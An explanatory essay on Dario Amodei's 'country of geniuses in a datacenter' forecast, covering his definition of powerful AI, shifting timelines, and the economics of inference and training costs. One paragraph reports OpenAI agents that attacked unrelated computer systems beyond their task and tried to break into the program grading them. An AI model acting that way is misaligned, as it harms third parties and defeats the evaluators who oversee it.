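# Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the falling cost of AI

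## What Amodei means by a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He trained and worked as a biologist before moving into AI in 2014, and was research vice president at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what AI might do for medicine, poverty and government if its development goes well. In it he defines the kind of AI he has in mind and sums it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Geniuses" refers to the AI's ability and "country" to its numbers. Amodei has since used the phrase in arguments about national security, chip sales to China and how fast companies should develop AI.

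Amodei has a stake in these forecasts. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose low-cost models prompted his January 2025 essay in favour of US export controls on advanced AI chips to China. Anthropic also gains customers and capital if people believe that very capable AI is close. When it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it listed Amodei's own reputation among the risks to investors, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of his latest essay, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). His stake does not make the forecasts wrong, but it is a reason to give more weight to any evidence from outside the company.

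### Training a model and running it

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers set these through training, a one-time computation in which the model predicts text and attempts tasks while an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the results. Training the strongest models takes weeks or months on a large cluster of specialised chips. It produces a file of fixed parameters that can be run any number of times on suitable hardware. The computation used in each run is called inference.

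Models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and the cost of inference grows with the number of tokens. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available for training or inference. People in the industry measure it in operations, chips or electrical power.

An instance, or copy, is one running session of a model. A developer can start many instances from the same file. They all have the same abilities, but each works on its own task and has no access to the others' work unless someone connects them. Each additional biologist needs decades of education, but after a model's very expensive training run, each additional copy costs only the compute to run it.

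### The six properties

Amodei dislikes the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and burdened with hype. He writes "powerful AI" instead, and *Machines of Loving Grace* gives it six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. His examples are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels and building difficult software from scratch.
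2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments or give instructions to people, and it does so with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and complete it alone, as a smart employee would, asking for clarification where necessary.
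4. It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The resources that trained it can afterwards run millions of instances, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The instances can work separately on unrelated tasks or together on one, perhaps with some groups specially trained for particular kinds of work.

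Amodei's standard is higher than "a good remote worker". A system that matched a competent professional at every desk job would still fall short of it in intelligence and in skill with the interfaces.

Amodei based the speed figure, by contrast, on systems that already existed. He observed that models in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. For a 500-word page, that means writing about 33 tokens a second. Larger models tend to run more slowly, but better chips speed them up, and he judged that the two effects had so far roughly cancelled out. He based the figure of millions of instances on the size of the clusters he expected companies to have by about 2027. Whether those clusters could run that many copies of a very large model at that speed is a separate question about cost.

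The definition does not specify the geniuses' motives. Amodei addressed them later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), where he allowed for anything from complete obedience to something strange and alien.

### Why he expects neither an instant transformation nor a negligible one

Amodei does not expect such a system to solve every scientific and engineering problem within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run. He also rejects the opposite view, that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising that concern seriously. But he says he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very clever people would make much faster progress, provided they can act in the world as well as analyse it.

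Amodei borrows a concept from economics to find a middle ground between these positions. The marginal return to a factor of production, such as labour or land, is the extra output from one more unit of it. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies the concept to intelligence by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. The answer depends on what else the task needs, and he names five things that can limit the benefit.

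Processes in the outside world, such as cell growth and conversations with people, happen at their own speed. Data may also be missing. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a prediction only slightly. Human constraints, such as the rules for clinical trials or people's reluctance to change their habits, slow things down, and an AI that respected people would not simply override them. Finally, no amount of intelligence will change the laws of physics.

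To see how the first of these works, suppose a biologist spends one week designing an experiment, three weeks waiting for cells to grow and one week analysing the result. An AI that thinks 100 times faster reduces the two weeks of thought to a few hours, but the cells still need three weeks. The whole cycle shrinks from five weeks to just over three, which makes it less than 1.7 times faster. If ten such cycles must follow one another, the project still takes more than half a year.

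Amodei's case for large effects therefore rests on choosing better experiments and running more of them at once. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. His main example is CRISPR, the gene-editing method. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise that it could be used to edit genes in general. The delay suggests to him a lack of insight rather than slow experiments. He also thinks many of these discoveries are independent of one another, so copies of the AI could pursue them in parallel. He presents the estimate as an educated guess, based on his experience as a biologist and a handful of cases.

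By 2026 Amodei was putting more weight on a different limit, the time organisations take to adopt a technology. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel, a podcaster who often interviews AI researchers, called slow adoption an excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. He argued that an AI should be easier to bring in than a new employee, because it can read a company's entire files in minutes and an employer can copy one that has already proved itself. Amodei answered that legal review, security permissions and staff training delay even products that plainly work. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, though not infinitely fast, and thought the trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the technology, or five at most.

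### How the forecast date has moved

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", but that it could also take much longer. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he gave 2026–2027.

A year later, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition in full and turned it into a thought experiment for a national security adviser, in which 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei introduced that number with "say" and did not derive it from a number of chips. He was also imprecise about speed, describing AI as working hundreds of times faster than people and then, in the same passage, giving the imaginary country ten actions for each human one.

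The essay also put powerful AI as little as "1–2 years away" and credited that estimate to *Machines of Loving Grace*. One to two years from October 2024 ends in October 2026, but the same interval from January 2026 means 2027 or the start of 2028.

Amodei gave his most explicit probabilities in the interview with Patel, where he put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent, and later at 95 or 99. He also had a hunch that it would take only one to three years, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing". He said "We don't have that now", and that everyone in Washington would know if such a system existed.

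In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* tied the date to the scaling curve, the relation between what a developer spends on training and how capable the model becomes. If that relation held for another year or two, powerful AI was the likely result, which puts its arrival between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The earliest date in his January 2025 range has moved from 2026 to mid-2027, while the latest has moved by only about half a year. His one-to-three-year hunch in the Patel interview extended to early 2029.

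Amodei's view of what drives progress has changed more than his predicted dates. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, he expected AI to help build better AI, but thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine. Early in 2026 he told Patel that coding models were speeding up the work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent in total, up from 5 percent six months earlier. By September he was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. Outside evidence supports him. In November a group found that Anthropic was developing its models twice as quickly as the year before, as ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

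Amodei now wants to delay the arrival he forecasts. In the September essay he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers spent it on safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) still opposed a pause but called for slower development. Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has put off the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh recounts. These delays are small compared with a forecast of one or two years. The law Amodei proposes would extend the 14-day wait to between 60 and 90 days.

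### How the systems of late 2026 measure up

The definition's first four properties concern what a single instance can do, and progress on them has been uneven.

AI's intelligence has advanced fastest in mathematics. In January 2026, Amodei could say only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems. AI systems have since proved some of the most famous open problems, so proving an unsolved theorem, his own example of what powerful AI could do, no longer distinguishes it from existing systems. AI was also already writing most of the code at the major AI companies by June, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

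A computer can check answers in both mathematics and programming, by verifying a formal proof line by line or running a program against tests, which gives training a clear signal to reward. Nobody can grade a novel or a plan for a Mars mission that way, and Amodei told Patel that such tasks were his one fundamental uncertainty, even on long timescales. He was almost sure that skill would carry over from the checkable tasks to the others, and said this was already happening. His November verdict, that AI is surpassing humans "in domain after domain", could be true even if large gaps remain in domains that are hard to grade. His definition covers most fields, so success in mathematics and programming is not enough to show that AI meets it.

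Models have quickly become much better at using a remote worker's interfaces. OSWorld tests how well a model carries out tasks on an ordinary desktop computer by looking at the screen and operating the mouse and keyboard. Amodei recalled to Patel that Anthropic's models scored about 15 percent when the company first released computer use in late 2024, and 65 to 70 percent by early 2026. He still counted unreliable computer use among the obstacles to deployment. Those scores predate the faster progress of the summer, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can finish the test's tasks, and the definition calls for more skill than the best humans have.

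METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can do. It records how long a skilled person needs for each task, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Amodei cited its figure for Claude Opus 4.5, about four hours, in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By the autumn of 2026, Sholto Douglas, a technical leader at Anthropic, was saying that models could do one to two days of work alone, like a junior member of the team, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic核心技术负责人称蒸馏会毁掉前沿研发，中美AI竞赛不会单边暂停* (2026). That is two to four times METR's figure, assuming eight-hour days.

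The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because Douglas gave no success rate for his. Users' impressions can also mislead. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools while their output fell by about 20 percent. Still, both figures place current systems well within the definition's "hours, days, or weeks" but short of its upper end.

Besides having stamina, a smart employee learns from experience. Patel complained that a model may do a seven-out-of-ten job on a simple editing task but, unlike a person, fail to improve with feedback over the following months. Amodei replied that a model can process a million tokens at once, which would take a person days or weeks to read, and that this might be enough. He also thought there was a good chance that models would be able to keep learning on the job within a year or two.

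AI agents are also weak at judging when to stop and ask. In the incident that Amodei gives as a main reason for slowing down, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that was grading them. Such agents can use the internet well and work together, but they don't behave like an employee who checks before exceeding instructions.

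Control of physical equipment is harder to score because it depends on the laboratory as much as on the model. Operating an instrument or robot that runs on software is another form of computer use, and for other equipment Amodei allows the model to direct a human assistant, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. Any system that can operate a computer reliably can therefore do this at a basic level. Running a research programme better than the best experimental scientists is much harder, and testing that ability is slow because it may take weeks to discover that an experiment on living cells was badly designed.

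## Whether powerful AI will be cheap or expensive to run when it first exists

The last two properties in Amodei's definition, millions of fast copies that can work separately or together, depend on cost as well as ability. A developer that can afford only a few hundred copies has the equivalent of a research institute rather than a country. Amodei expects millions because the developer will already have the machines to run them. Critics reply that the first system to reach a new level of ability may use so much computation on each task that it costs more than hiring a person to do it.

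### Reusing the training hardware

Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so the chips that spent months on training can afterwards run many copies. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*. A model goes through the equivalent of millions of days of experience in training, and hardware that can handle that much can also run millions of copies. He guessed that the chips used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could run "maybe a million" copies of it, though he had not done the calculation and thought the number might be lower. Another estimate from the same period is 300,000 copies, each writing ten words a second.

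Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, reached a much larger number in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes. Drawing on a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he assumed that a human-level system would take 10^30 operations to train and 10^14 operations a second to run. Dividing the first by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computation used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

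Karnofsky's result depends heavily on the size of the training run, which he imagined taking place around 2036. A million chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need more than 30 years to complete its 10^30 operations. If powerful AI arrives in the next few years, its developer will have trained it with far less computation, and the hardware used for training will run far fewer copies.

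These estimates also assume that the developer still has the chips when training ends. A developer that rented them has to pay again to run the model, and chips that are running copies can't train the next model. This objection is weak for a system as valuable as the one Amodei describes, because investors who paid for a speculative training run would probably pay at least as much to use a successful result.

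### How many copies a million chips can run

A simple formula gives the number of copies that a cluster can run at once:

copies = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) ÷ (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per copy)

The top line is the useful computation available each second. Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that goes into useful arithmetic. The bottom line is the computation one copy needs each second. Producing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter. Many large models use only part of the network for each token, so they have fewer active parameters than total parameters.

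For example, a cluster of a million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 10 percent utilisation, would supply 10^20 useful operations a second. A copy of a model with 200 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^13 operations a second to write 50 tokens a second, so the cluster could run 5 million copies. At 500 tokens a second, it could run 500,000. Amodei's definition gives the number of copies and their speed separately, but both depend on the same supply of computation.

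More detailed modelling supports the first result. In *Inference economics of language models*, Erdil (2025) worked out how companies can best serve large models on Nvidia's H100 chips, which run at about the speed assumed above. Using a third-party description of GPT-4's design, he found that 100 chips can efficiently answer 213 requests at once, each at 61 tokens a second. That is about two copies per chip, or 2 million on a million chips. For DeepSeek-V3, which has fewer active parameters, his figures imply about 4.6 million copies at 116 tokens a second. "Millions" is therefore a reasonable estimate for a cluster of that size, provided powerful AI is not much larger than these models.

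High speed costs more than the formula implies. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce each token, so operators process many requests together and share each read among them. Faster replies require smaller batches and more chips for each batch, and those chips lose time exchanging results with one another. In Erdil's model, GPT-4 reaches at most 106 tokens a second, with 460 chips working on a single request. At that speed, a million chips could run only about 2,200 copies. No operator would choose this arrangement for ordinary work, but it shows how steeply the cost can rise. Erdil gives maximum speeds on H100s for five large models, and none exceeds 215 tokens a second, so the 500 in the illustration would need different hardware. Groq, a company whose specialised chips have much faster memory, was generally two to three times as fast as the quickest services using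 Nvidia chips.

Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed assumes that faster chips will keep offsetting the slowdown from larger models. Erdil's results suggest that chips alone will not be enough. As a rule of thumb, a model that uses all its parameters for every token slows down with the square root of its size, so one that is ten times larger runs at about a third of the speed. Each new generation of Nvidia chips he studied raised speed by only about 25 percent at a given cost per token, so recovering the lost speed would take five generations. Software has also helped. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, which can double the speed at the same cost.

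The two speeds in Amodei's 2026 essay, ten times and hundreds of times faster than people, would have very different costs. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces slightly less than one token a second. Writing hundreds of times faster would take several hundred tokens a second, more than is possible in Erdil's model for large models on H100s. A tenfold advantage is much easier to achieve, and it leaves enough speed for the AI to write several tokens of reasoning for every token of finished work.

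### What a copy costs

Suppose that a gigawatt of computing capacity costs $10–15 billion a year, and that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling and other equipment. A million chips then cost $14–21 billion a year, or $14,000–21,000 each. Erdil's assumed rental price of $2 an hour comes to about $17,500 a year, which is in the same range. Dividing the total among the copies gives the following costs:

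| Use of the million chips | Number running at once | Yearly cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at 50 tokens a second | 5 million | $3,000–4,000 |
| Copies at 500 tokens a second | 500,000 | $30,000–40,000 |
| Expert workers who each need 100 copies at 50 tokens a second | 50,000 | $300,000–400,000 |

The last row assumes that expert work takes 100 times as many tokens as the simple case. The extra tokens could come from 100 copies attempting each problem in parallel, with the best answer chosen, which would cut the country's population to a hundredth but keep its speed. They could also come from one copy reasoning for 100 times as long. The population would then stay the same, but each member would take 100 times as long to finish, so a model that writes 100 times faster than a person would have no speed advantage.

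Even the expensive AI workers in this example may be worth their price. An engineer who costs $120 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year costs $240,000 a year. The AI worker costs more per year but runs day and night, so it costs about $32–48 an hour. If it works at a human pace, it remains cheaper than the engineer until it uses roughly 250 to 375 times as many tokens as in the simple case.

Long tasks add another cost, because the model has to retrieve a stored record of everything it has read and written so far. Erdil calculated that for Mistral Large 2, reading a 100,000-token record from memory alone costs about $6 per million tokens produced, compared with $2–3 per million for the cheapest copies in the table. Newer designs compress the record, and he expected DeepSeek-V3 to be around six times cheaper than Mistral Large 2 at that length.

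### Why the best results may cost more than a person

Developers can often get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, which is called inference scaling. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses a chart of mathematics competition scores from OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model. About 100 times more inference raised the score from around 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more of one kind of training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but someone has to pay for long reasoning each time. If the strongest abilities come mainly from inference, each genius will be expensive to run, however many chips the developer owns.

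The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), looked for this effect in AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. METR had published a chart showing how the length of the tasks each agent could complete 50 percent of the time rose with the money spent on it. Ord divided the cost by that length to get an hourly rate to compare with a human engineer's, which is about $120.

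An agent's hourly rate falls at first, because extra spending lets it handle disproportionately longer tasks, and then rises as the returns shrink. Ord found that the lowest rate ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Rates were much higher near the limit of what an agent could do. Grok 4's rose to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 at its limit of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks. At these limits, the agents also fail half the time.

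Agents that could do longer tasks tended to have higher hourly rates, so Ord concluded that METR's trend might partly reflect heavy spending. If so, a forecast based on that trend gives the date when a task becomes possible, which is earlier than the date when it becomes affordable. He called the evidence moderate and noted that the chart covered few models. METR had also estimated the OpenAI costs from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model, so the true figures could be several times lower.

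Bills may also be rising because AI agents are taking on larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a task can cost more. The task may be one that would also cost more to give to a person, or the agent may spend more relative to the human cost. Only the second makes AI less competitive. Redwood, an AI safety group, suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrated the point with invented data. It also allowed for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably in part by using much more computation relative to human cost.

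Ord accepts the distinction, since he says that costs and task lengths could both triple every year without making AI less competitive. The disagreement is about what the data show, and his method has a serious flaw. An agent's 50 percent limit depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the limit. The budget has to be large enough for those long tasks, but Ord divides it by the limit. This is like calculating an hourly rate by dividing the price of a four-hour job by an hour and a half.

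METR's records of individual attempts avoid this problem, and they support the case for cheap AI. GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29. Across leading models, successes on tasks near the 50 percent limit cost roughly 3 percent of what a person would charge, and this share showed no upward trend with task length. Successful attempts are probably cheaper than average, and failed attempts by some reasoning models were expensive. But at 3 percent per attempt, a company could buy ten attempts for less than a third of the human cost, if it had a cheap way to recognise the one that worked.

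That condition is easier to meet in software, where tests are quick, than in laboratory research. Powerful AI might therefore be cheap to run but expensive to use, because separating its good ideas from its bad ones takes skilled people and equipment.

### How long a high price would last

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compiles current and past prices for running benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. It finds that the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Over the same period, the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because the leading model keeps changing. Powerful AI will be a leading model when it first appears, so its initial price is more likely to follow the rising trend. The price of that level of ability would then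 follow the falling trend.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, also estimates that the cost falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year, and gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens of output to score around 27 percent. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, but a threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to a factor of about five a year. Amodei's example, a tenfold fall in 15 months, is equivalent to a factor of about six a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices per token at constant quality had already fallen more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though unevenly across tasks.

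Developers lower the price of AI by training small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reach an answer in fewer words, and writing software that makes better use of each chip. These methods also let the same cluster run more copies of a model. Newer chips and competition between sellers reduce prices too, but they don't help a developer get more from the machines it already has. The number of copies in the "country" would therefore grow more slowly than prices fell, unless the developer bought more hardware.

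If a system cost ten times as much as a person when it first appeared, and its cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would become as cheap as a person in 12 to 17 months. If it cost 100 times as much, this would take two to three years. That is a long time compared with Amodei's forecasts, in which powerful AI itself may be only a year or two away. Until the cost fell, the developer would have to reserve the system for its most valuable problems.

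The decline could also slow. Epoch AI points out that there is probably a minimum size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well its developer trains it. Small models that imitate larger ones also tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate the saving on real work. This matters more for Amodei's geniuses than for routine office tasks, because a cheaper model that matches the original on tests but fails on unfamiliar problems would not replace it in research.

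## Why falling costs have led to more spending on AI, not less

A given level of ability may become 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, but Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that AI companies use each saving to train a smarter model, so their spending keeps rising. In January 2025, investors apparently concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. DeepSeek had just released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American ones for much less money, and shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent. Amodei called the fall "baffling".

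### Scaling, multipliers and new kinds of training

Amodei starts from the scaling curve, on which spending more on training improves a model smoothly, but each equal improvement costs ten times as much as the one before. In his illustration, a $1 million model solves 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. He thinks one such improvement may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a doctorate.

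A compute multiplier shifts the whole curve, so with a 2x multiplier the developer reaches 40 percent for $5 million instead of $10 million. Multipliers come from better software, new chips and changes to a model's design. Amodei says every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of 2x and occasionally one of 10x. Multipliers compound, so four small ones together give about 2x.

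His illustration can be written as a formula:

percentage of tasks solved = 20 + 20 × log₁₀(multiplier × budget in $ millions)

A 2x multiplier adds about 6 percentage points at any budget. Suppose each point is worth $5 million to the company. It should then keep spending until another $5 million buys only one more point, which happens at a budget of about $43 million. The multiplier doesn't change that figure, so the company spends the same amount and gets a better model. Its best budget rises only if further points are worth more than earlier ones, as they might be once a model is reliable enough to take over a whole job. If each point were worth $10 million, the best budget would double.

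Amodei assumes that the value rises in this way. He writes that companies respond to each saving by moving along the curve faster because what lies at its end is so valuable, and that they are limited only by their money. His argument therefore depends both on how much customers will pay for greater intelligence and on how fast costs fall.

Sometimes developers also find a new kind of training to scale up. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly expanded pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 they began focusing more on reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers and teaches it to reason step by step. Companies had spent so little on this stage that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. DeepSeek made R1 by adding such a stage to its existing model V3, and Amodei thought this addition was probably very cheap. He expected the period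 of large gains from small budgets to end quickly as companies raised their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

Later measurements confirm that reinforcement learning made a large difference. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137, below o3, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared, the best score on its own version of the index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models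 without such training.

### How fast training costs fall

In 2020, Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.68 a year. That figure didn't include gains from better hardware or more efficient use of it. Amodei thought progress had since sped up, and guessed that the factor was about 4 a year by early 2025.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about six each year. Over two years, that is a factor of 36, compared with 16 for Amodei's guess. The paper places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more on easier ones. This makes it possible to compare models that were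 never tested on the same benchmark, and to estimate how much less compute a later model needs to reach the same level.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually attribute to algorithms any improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes. This method assumes that a better algorithm helps small and large training runs equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found instead that the largest gains appear only at large scale. Frontier developers had become tens of thousands of times more efficient, while small developers had gained much less, at a pace closer to that of hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had found little sign in its data of improvements that grow with scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

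If algorithmic improvements save much more in larger training runs, companies have another reason to spend. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the example of a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network for each token. He supposes, using invented numbers, that it gives a 1.1x saving in a small run and a 4x saving in one 100,000 times larger. A company that responded to such a discovery by shrinking its training runs would lose most of the benefit.

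### Whether DeepSeek-V3 broke the trend

DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Commentators compared this cost with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei instead used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the comparison, which he said had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

Amodei estimated that about a year of normal progress should make a model of the same quality 3 to 4 times cheaper. He also judged V3 to be weaker than the leading American models, which he thought accounted for another factor of 2 in cost. A cost about 8 times lower would therefore be on trend, and V3 would beat the trend only if Sonnet had cost more than about $45 million.

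The interval in this calculation is too long by Amodei's own account, since elsewhere in the essay he puts the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. Correcting it helps DeepSeek, while using the faster rate that Ho and colleagues measured helps Amodei:

| Yearly fall in training cost | Gap between the models | Expected saving, including the factor of 2 | V3 beats the trend if Sonnet cost more than |
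|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | About a year (Amodei's sum) | 8x | $45 million |
| 4x | 7–10 months | 4.5–6.3x | $25–35 million |
| 6x | 7–10 months | 5.7–8.9x | $32–50 million |

If "a few $10M's" means $20–40 million, V3's cost was near the trend in all three cases. The weakest part of the calculation is the factor of 2, which is a competitor's judgement of DeepSeek's product. Without that factor, and assuming Sonnet cost $30 million and costs fell fourfold a year, V3 cost about half as much as expected. That would put DeepSeek roughly half a year ahead of the trend, which is impressive but far short of the hundredfold saving that headlines implied.

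Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese AI engineer's rebuttal of Amodei, accepts much of this. It rejects his case for export controls but describes DeepSeek's V3 as the inevitable next step, reached by pushing existing techniques to their limits.

The $5.6 million also covers only one run. According to press reports that Amodei could not confirm, DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, which together could have finished the V3 run in 56 hours. Developers use the rest of their chips' time to test ideas, repeat failed runs and train larger models. Amodei guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many chips as DeepSeek, a much smaller difference than the one between $6 million and billions of dollars.

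### What a leading model costs to train in 2026

In the same essay, Amodei predicted that companies would soon train "multi-billion dollar models" and that the figure would keep rising. He also wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars.

Anthropic's figures cast doubt on the first prediction. In December 2026 its chief science officer published the pretraining losses of its models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

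Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves about 40 percent of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 an hour. A million H100s could finish it in three days.

The true cost could be higher. The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In that stage the model spends much of its time generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. If utilisation averaged only 10 percent, the same number of operations would cost about $560 million. Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply that "most" does not rule out the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. But many others used considerably less, and for a typical 2026 Claude model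 even $560 million is well short of the billions Amodei expected.

The company's total spending has grown much faster than this. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. At the 2026 rate, a year's spending would pay for about 70 runs at the high cost estimate or nearly 290 at the low one.

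AI developers spend most of their money on things other than final training runs. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion going to research compute, $2.7 billion to inference and $2.9 billion to staff and other costs. The $4.1 billion would have covered 29 final training runs at $140 million each, but much of it presumably went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that Anthropic never released. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts because they went public in January 2026. Their spending leaned even further towards research, with MiniMax spending almost four times as much on research compute as on inference, and Z.ai about twenty times as much.

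Amodei's forecast of millions of chips seems to describe whole companies better. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s. It put Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, and Anthropic well behind OpenAI. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, so "tens of billions" is right for a year's use but too low for building the data centres. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, two million chips would need nearly three such sites, costing more than $100 billion.

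Customers also account for part of the growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the market as a case of the Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use that total spending rises. It puts the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion.

### How much compute a company dares to buy

In early 2026, Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute if it expected a country of geniuses within one to three years. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build, so a company must order them before it knows its revenue. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, enough to justify buying $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But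 if the company bought that much and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

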